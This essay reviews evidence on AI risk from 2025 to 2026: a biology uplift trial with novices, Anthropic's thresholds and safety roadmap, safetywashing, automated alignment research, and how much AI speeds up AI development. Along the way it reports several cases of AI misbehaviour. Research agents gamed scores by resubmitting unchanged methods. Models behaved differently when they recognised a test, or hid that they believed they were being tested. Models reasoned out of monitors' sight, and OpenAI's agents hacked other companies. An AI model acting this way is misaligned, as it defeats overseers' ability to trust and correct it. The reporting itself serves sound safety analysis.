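Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results of Active Site's trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help someone who had got past the safeguards.

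Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had a fully equipped laboratory, low-risk materials and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The five tasks covered basic skills relevant to building a virus, and the main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

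Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected predictions from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions:

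| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast overall | 12% | 27% |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but there were so few virologists that the difference between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

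The main result is also very uncertain. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate by 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the 6.6% rate without AI, that interval implies a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence against the 27% that the median forecaster expected, but it can't distinguish a model that hinders novices from one that more than doubles their success rate.

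More detailed measures favoured AI slightly. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and those with AI finished about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a person who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. After seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

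The models helped most when participants needed step-by-step instructions. When participants had to choose the right materials for a task, the models often gave wrong answers, which a novice would have trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. Two in five participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

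AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology problems as novices with only the internet. A company that tested only written answers could easily overestimate how much its model would help in a laboratory.

The trial may overstate the danger outside the laboratory, because Active Site supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. It may also understate the danger, because an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

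Two of the funders, the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. AI companies therefore had some indirect influence through the Forum. But the researchers registered the main measure before the trial began and analysed the data without knowing who had used AI, which left little room to shape the result.

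### What the trial cost and when it finished

Staffing the trial was a bigger obstacle than paying for it. Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, and two well-known biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But the trial needed four people's full attention for over a year, and Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such a complicated operation is the main reason there are so few of these studies.

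Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that participants received two models partway through, GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session and nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4.

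Six days later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) said that the company's models passed most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company had supported the laboratory trial to get better evidence, but wrote that the results "remain ambiguous," especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

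Anthropic also found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. Adding safeguards as a precaution solved the immediate problem without too much burden. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, which was hard to do while it was unsure whether a model had reached one. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals.

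Better science would remove only part of this ambiguity because, as Hong and colleagues point out, experts don't agree on how much help to a novice is enough to matter.

### Whose decision could the result still change?

The trial began too late to inform the release of Opus 4, one of the models the participants used. It could have informed a later decision about whether to keep ASL-3 in place for that model, but it would have had to persuade Anthropic that the danger was small, and it was not powerful enough to do that.

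Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of success, because so few people succeeded. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its models have such an effect, and that the trial would raise a false alarm 5% of the time. After a trial that detects nothing, the chance is still 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.475), or about 40%. In the earlier invented example about the value of information, safeguards were worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeded 10%, so a company in that position would keep them. The actual result was somewhat more reassuring than simply detecting nothing, because the group with AI did slightly worse, but probably not reassuring enough to change that decision.

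By a standard calculation, reducing the chance of missing a doubling from 50% to about 10% would take more than 400 people in each group. Researchers could also run the trial for longer or choose easier tasks, so that more people succeed and differences are easier to see.

The result changed some forecasters' estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again, 26 had lowered their estimate, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nobody has pointed to a safeguard that a company added, removed or postponed as a result.

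The trial may be more valuable as a baseline, because it provides a figure for how many novices can do this work without AI, which experts used to disagree about. The forecasters said that if a 2026 trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. They thought this unlikely, predicting a success rate of only 7% with AI in 2026. But a study can be worth running even if an important result is unlikely, as long as that result would change what a company does.

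### A proposal for two trials a year

Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial each time. Righetti suggests keeping quick tests for every release and running a large trial about twice a year to check whether the quick tests measure the right thing. Each trial could cover several companies' models, because most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials.

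In an invented example, a model that scores 60 on a quick test raises novices' success by 3 percentage points in one trial, and a model that scores 80 raises it by 12 points in the next. A company whose new model scores 75 could then expect an increase of about 10 points and choose its safeguards accordingly, without waiting for another trial.

This works only if the quick test can still distinguish between models. If every new model scores close to 100, the company can't use the test to tell which of them helps novices more. The trials would also have to assign people to particular models. In 2025, participants could switch freely between companies' models, so the result reflects a mix of models and can't be matched to one model's score.

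Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. Anthropic has adjusted biology safeguards after a release, although so far mostly to loosen them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many harmless questions had triggered them. The company still barred work in sensitive fields such as virology.

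A developer that publishes a model's weights can't tighten its safeguards afterwards. The same is true if somebody steals the weights, so a company can't safely wait for a trial before deciding how well to protect them. Even with a closed model, tightening the safeguards doesn't take back advice the model has already given.

Righetti accepts that operating at a higher risk for a few months may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. By a rough estimate based on the forecasts, expected deaths would rise by about 200 if the yearly risk of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people rose from 0.3% to 0.7% and nobody responded for six months. That figure covers every cause and every company's models, so any single model would account for only part of it. But good classifiers take months to build, and the figure is large enough that companies should prepare safeguards before a trial shows a need for them,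 as Righetti also recommends.

### The higher threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating the question about novices as largely settled. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty," that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

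Another trial with novices would therefore do little to change Anthropic's safeguards, unless it persuaded the company to relax them. The more important question now is whether a model can help experts do something new. That is much harder to test, because expert teams are hard to recruit, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research may be dangerous.

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. In its trial, expert teams used the model on difficult scientific problems, and graders assessed their reports. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

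In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the other. These opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without AI. In the 2025 trial, people without AI became more confident over time that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic released the model to the public as Fable 5.2, with classifiers that block most biology research tasks. Organisations can apply through a verification programme for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust.

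Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. He described these judgments as mostly "vibes," in which each model does a little better than the last and the company decides whether that is enough. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in the models' usefulness if somebody found a way around their weaknesses.

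To deal with the first complaint, Anthropic could publish, before testing its next model, the feasibility score that would count as reaching CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition of the threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes up to August, so scoring older models against each new definition would also help. The second complaint is harder to answer, because a team with 16 hours to test a model may not find a technique that someone else discovers months after the model's release. Anthropic could repeat the exercise on models already in use and tighten their safeguards if the scores rise sharply.

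## Anthropic's published safety goals and its changes of priority

An if-then commitment specifies what a company will do once a model reaches a threshold, but not which safety work the company should finish before the model reaches it. In February 2026, after finding its own thresholds ambiguous, Anthropic began publishing a list of safety goals with target dates, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). The roadmap covers four areas: security (preventing theft or sabotage of its models), safeguards (preventing misuse), alignment (preventing the models from causing harm on their own) and policy (proposals for governments).

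Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the goals as public goals against which the company will grade its own progress, "not hard commitments". Anthropic can change them, but it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because the company can't meet it. Employees and the board see the full Roadmap, while the public version leaves out some details that could help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

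Anthropic thinks it is plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. The broadest security goal isn't due until July 2027, so it could easily be met too late.

### The record to October 2026

Anthropic records every change, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of the goals it has finished, changed or dropped. An outsider can therefore compare what the company promised with what it later counted as success. It set eight goals in February:

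| Goal | Original target | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two, one of them later postponed; both now "broadly achieved" |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Keep Claude's training and testing in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
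| Automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of AI development, which AI checks for problems | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The automated search is the most impressive result. Anthropic pays outsiders a bounty for finding ways around the classifiers that block help with weapons. It wanted an internal method that would do at least as well as all of them combined, but was only moderately confident that it could build one. It then compared its automated system with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

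Luck is an unlikely explanation. Even if the three generations of classifiers added no independent evidence, a system evenly matched with the best submission would beat it on all eight questions only once in 256 attempts. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic has also not yet published the details outsiders would need to check the scoring.

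#### The postponed security project

One of Anthropic's ambitious security projects was a small prototype of a research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase, a list of the necessary components and a rough cost analysis, by 15 May. Ten days before that date, it postponed the phase to 30 September and moved the resources to its broad security improvements, which it expected to reduce risk more. Early discussions had also made it sceptical that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

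This counts as prioritisation because Anthropic named the work it was delaying, the work it preferred and its reasons, which few of the agendas in earlier sections do. It did not publish an estimate of either project's benefits, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well.

In October, Anthropic said it had broadly achieved the goal. It had built a prototype and listed the controls it needed, but had done little work on the physical security that the original description included. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so its doubts in May may have been too pessimistic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

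#### The retired alignment goal

Anthropic completed some parts of its alignment goal. It kept a public version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave, and included evidence from interpretability in its recent model reports. It also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended.

Another part of the goal was to check training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Stopping makes sense if the check only repeated the reviews. But the goal covered only conflicts that Claude could detect, and the check and the reviews may have missed the same problems. Anthropic could test for this by planting known bad examples in the data and counting how many the check catches.

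On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. It did not say whether it had met it. In July, it had already loosened one part of the goal, in what it called a clarification. The original goal was to publish a new constitution within 90 days of an internal update. After the change, the 90 days started when Anthropic deployed a model trained on the new text, which happens later.

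Apart from that rule, alignment is now the only one of the four areas without a dated goal. Anthropic's policy requires its regular risk reports to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals, so the next report should explain the decision more fully.

### What the goals measure

Most of the completed goals were outputs, such as a report on data retention, which doesn't protect anyone until the company changes how it keeps data. That report contributed to a larger project to change those practices for some future models, but Anthropic chose not to set a public goal for the project. The policy goals are also outputs. One of the new ones is very easy to meet, since Anthropic only has to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

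Some of the security work has produced a working safeguard. While building a prototype to verify that a model's outputs come from the right set of weights, Anthropic began signing all the text that its models produce internally. The signing has already caught one harmless fault, but nobody yet knows whether it would catch a skilled attacker.

The automated search for weaknesses is a better tool, but it reduces risk only if Anthropic fixes what it finds. To measure that, Anthropic could run the same search on each new generation of classifiers and publish how much longer it takes to succeed. Similarly, it could test automated attack investigations by having staff hide simulated attacks among ordinary use. If, hypothetically, investigators found 40 of 100 simulated attacks before the new system was in place and 70 afterwards, that result would be much better evidence about risk than the system's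 launch date.

Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but this total doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain. The Roadmap also has no goal for inputs, such as the share of computing power that the company devotes to safety.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Even a direct test of a model's behaviour can be a poor measure of safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they gave each model a single capability score:

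capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's standardised result on each test, and the weights w are those that best separate the models. This one score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

Ren and colleagues found that general ability had a correlation of 78.7% with scores on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, and 62.1% with scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Researchers often used both as measures of alignment with human preferences. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues consider a safety benchmark with a similarly high figure not very distinct from general ability. MT-Bench's correlation with training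 compute was 79.8%. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher "alignment" score and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high, because a more capable model may misunderstand fewer instructions and cause fewer accidents. But a funder who wants to know whether safety research is working has to separate its effect from improvements that would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test of something irrelevant would also have a low correlation.

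Ren and colleagues' results describe models from 2024 or earlier, and some safety properties now seem to get worse as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor by reading what it writes. A trend like this would be a negative correlation on Ren and colleagues' measure, and a company that looked only at tests that improve with capability would miss it.

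Another problem is that models can recognise tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how a test works. Contrary to what one might expect, they respected warnings more often in real use than in a comparable test. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

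### Ten failures that researchers could measure

A more direct way to test safety research is to keep the model fixed and change only its training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did this for ten problems, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and invented claims. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small models and used the results to improve their next attempts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours.

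Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving results on only the easiest benchmark.

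Chen and colleagues took other precautions to make the scores harder to inflate. They hid the test questions and an entire separate benchmark from the agents, and they rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. That check rules out methods that raise safety scores by making the model useless, but not methods that raise them by making the model more capable. A general improvement large enough to do that is unlikely with about 30 minutes of training on the same small model.

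For all ten problems, the agents' leading method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost all the problems in longer simulated conversations. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The comparison with people is less conclusive. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. With that many attempts, some of the advantage is probably luck. A few agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score. Chen and colleagues excluded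 the 2.4% of the 1,601 runs in which monitors found some form of cheating.

Anthropic could use this approach to set a measurable alignment goal. It might promise to close half the gap on each of several known problems by a certain date, and have an outside body choose the tests and keep them secret. This would make it harder for the company to choose a favourable measure afterwards. The goal would still leave out problems that nobody can measure well. Chen and colleagues contrast failures like these ten, which benchmarks can measure, with harder tasks, such as supervising an AI system whose work people can't check.

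### A shorter horizon for interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. It used to focus on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how those parts produce behaviour. According to Lindsey, the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

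The earlier programme had run into difficulties. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the excitement in 2023, when researchers matched combinations of artificial neurons to concepts. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and using the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year before Anthropic's announcement. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could work on directly, with experiments to measure progress.

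Lindsey's main reason is that safety staff need these tools now. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, somebody has to examine their internal activity. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal a forbidden action. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published an example of the new approach, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to translate internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

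This is prioritisation by time horizon, and whether it makes sense depends on how long the important decisions will remain open. Suppose a one-year project has a 50% chance of producing a benefit of 10, and a five-year project has a 20% chance of producing a benefit of 100. If timing didn't matter, their expected benefits would be 5 and 20. If the short project's result has a 90% chance of still being useful in one year, its expected benefit falls to 4.5, and the long project is better only if its result has more than a 22.5% chance of still being useful in five years. Someone who expects AI to automate most research in 2027 could reasonably doubt that the chance is that high.

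#### The case for longer-term research

This calculation, like value of information, is poorly suited to basic research. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. Thinking too much about impact might therefore steer researchers away from the best work. The historical examples are selective, since most curious scientists don't make discoveries of that importance, but a funder who supports only research with predictable uses will miss such discoveries.

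Short-term work may also solve the wrong problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, November 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. If the most dangerous failures appear only in more capable systems, tools that work on today's models may not be enough.

Fully explaining a network may also be easier than the field came to believe. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of its "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important but warns that it doesn't mean researchers will soon solve interpretability. Even after learning what each part does, researchers would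 still have to understand how billions of parts work together.

Much better interpretability could have large benefits. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* suggests that it could let developers weaken the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception and watch for them while people use the model. Lindsey's team still does some basic science, so Anthropic hasn't abandoned this possibility.

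### Goals that a company can rewrite

The main criticism of the Roadmap is that Anthropic can always change it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the February policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and pointed out that nothing in it automatically blocks a release. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he discusses a related complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the new policy abandons the company's earlier promise to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its competitors do.

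Anthropic replies that public goals act as a "forcing function." Many of them need cooperation between departments and can conflict with commercial priorities, so a published date makes it harder for managers to keep putting the work off. The company cites its ASL-3 safeguards as an earlier success. But the policy at the time required those safeguards for any model that reached the threshold, so a delay could have held up a product, whereas missing a Roadmap goal does not.

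The record since February somewhat supports the reply. Anthropic finished the automated search almost three months early, though it had only moderate confidence in it, and has published several of its own shortfalls. It is impossible to tell how much of this work it would have done without the Roadmap. In May, the company decided that a public goal for data retention would add little because other internal processes were enough.

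A binding plan would also have a drawback, since it could have forced Anthropic to continue with the isolated networks in May even though it thought other security work would do more good. But it is hard to distinguish a change made for that reason from one a company makes because it has failed or because the work has become inconvenient. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its scaling policy about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Anthropic could also ask the reviewers to grade its results on each goal against the goal's original wording. The company could then still change its plans, but it would not decide alone whether it had succeeded.

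## Measuring how fast AI speeds up AI development, and decisions about pace

Anthropic timed most of its safety goals around its forecast for automated research. Testing such a forecast requires measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research. In 2026 this speedup also became an issue for lawmakers, because people inside AI companies began asking for the means to slow it down.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading US AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and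 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the mechanisms ready, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

The signatories worried that competition and automated research would together make AI advance too quickly. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* said that AI had not reached this point and might never do so, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

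A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, find three claims implicit in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be very risky, and an option to slow down is a good way to reduce the risk. Most of the measurements published since then are relevant only to the first claim, so a government could accept them all and still doubt that a delay would help.

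### Anthropic's own figures

In September 2026, Anthropic published measures of how much of its research Claude leads, how it monitors its AI agents, and how much of its research computing goes to safety.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The size of the increase depends heavily on what the models counted as "leading." Anthropic could check the ratings by having staff rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' answers.

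The 26% also doesn't measure a speed-up. Even if Claude took over 26% of the work and finished it instantly, people doing the rest at their old pace would need 74% of the original time, so research would be at most about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from Claude helping with the work that people still lead.

The safety figure comes from one sample week in July, when about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company did not tell investors how much it spends on safety research and described the returns as unclear. The 6% measures effort rather than results, and a single week's figure can't show a trend. The figure would be more useful if Anthropic published it every month and named a level below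 which it would move computing power from other research to safety.

### METR's assessment

Anthropic also let an outside organization, METR, examine its data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, its researchers saw material including figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. They also interviewed staff.

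The researchers then asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. To answer the first question, they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Kaplan later used to argue against limits based on pre-training loss. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

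METR's overall estimate, published on 5 November, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, which is wider than the range for the index alone. Anthropic would now make in one year the progress that previously took between about 16 months and three years.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without the extra help from AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so that help makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

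This helps to reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's August risk report. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, although it was less sure than before because its tests were becoming too easy. METR measured Anthropic's pace against its own earlier pace, while Anthropic used its estimated current pace without AI as the baseline. The 1.7 leaves out any help researchers already got from AI before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI use should give a higher figure. However, METR concluded in a separate November review that the August report had understated the acceleration.

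In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

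#### Could the estimate be wrong?

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes this objection at length. Benchmarks mostly use clear-cut problems because a computer has to mark the answers, whereas research inside a company is messy. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that its models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts had implied. Naam used hardly any Anthropic data, because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models may therefore be improving twice as fast on benchmarks but considerably less than twice as fast at research.

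Progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster than it was. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times during the assessment and are not confident in this conclusion.

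METR's team also disagreed internally about some of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that METR's researchers had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. I find the estimate more credible because it differed from what they expected, although that doesn't solve the problem with the benchmarks.

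### What Anthropic decided, and when

The order of events helps to separate the decisions that could have followed from METR's assessment from those that could not:

| Date in 2026 | Statement or decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower improvement in capabilities | Faster progress since the summer; the Hugging Face incident |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors it has delayed pretraining a new model | Protecting the model's weights from theft |
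| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment | |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Expected future models and its overall rate of progress |
| 30 November | Amodei gives details of the delay and announces a 14-day wait | A higher standard of security and alignment; a first step towards a speed limit |

By September, Amodei was already convinced that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He had access to Anthropic's data, but he made this judgement before METR had finished.

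The delay also came before METR's report, so the published measurement can't have influenced it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the October filing had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month." In November, Amodei specified at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic alone decides what is satisfactory. Its staff could see the same trend as METR, so the acceleration itself may have influenced them.

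The threshold declaration has the closest connection to a measurement. In an amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of how fast it was progressing overall and what it expected its future models to do. It did not rest the decision on the behaviour of its current models. METR had estimated the rate of progress five days earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, had read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

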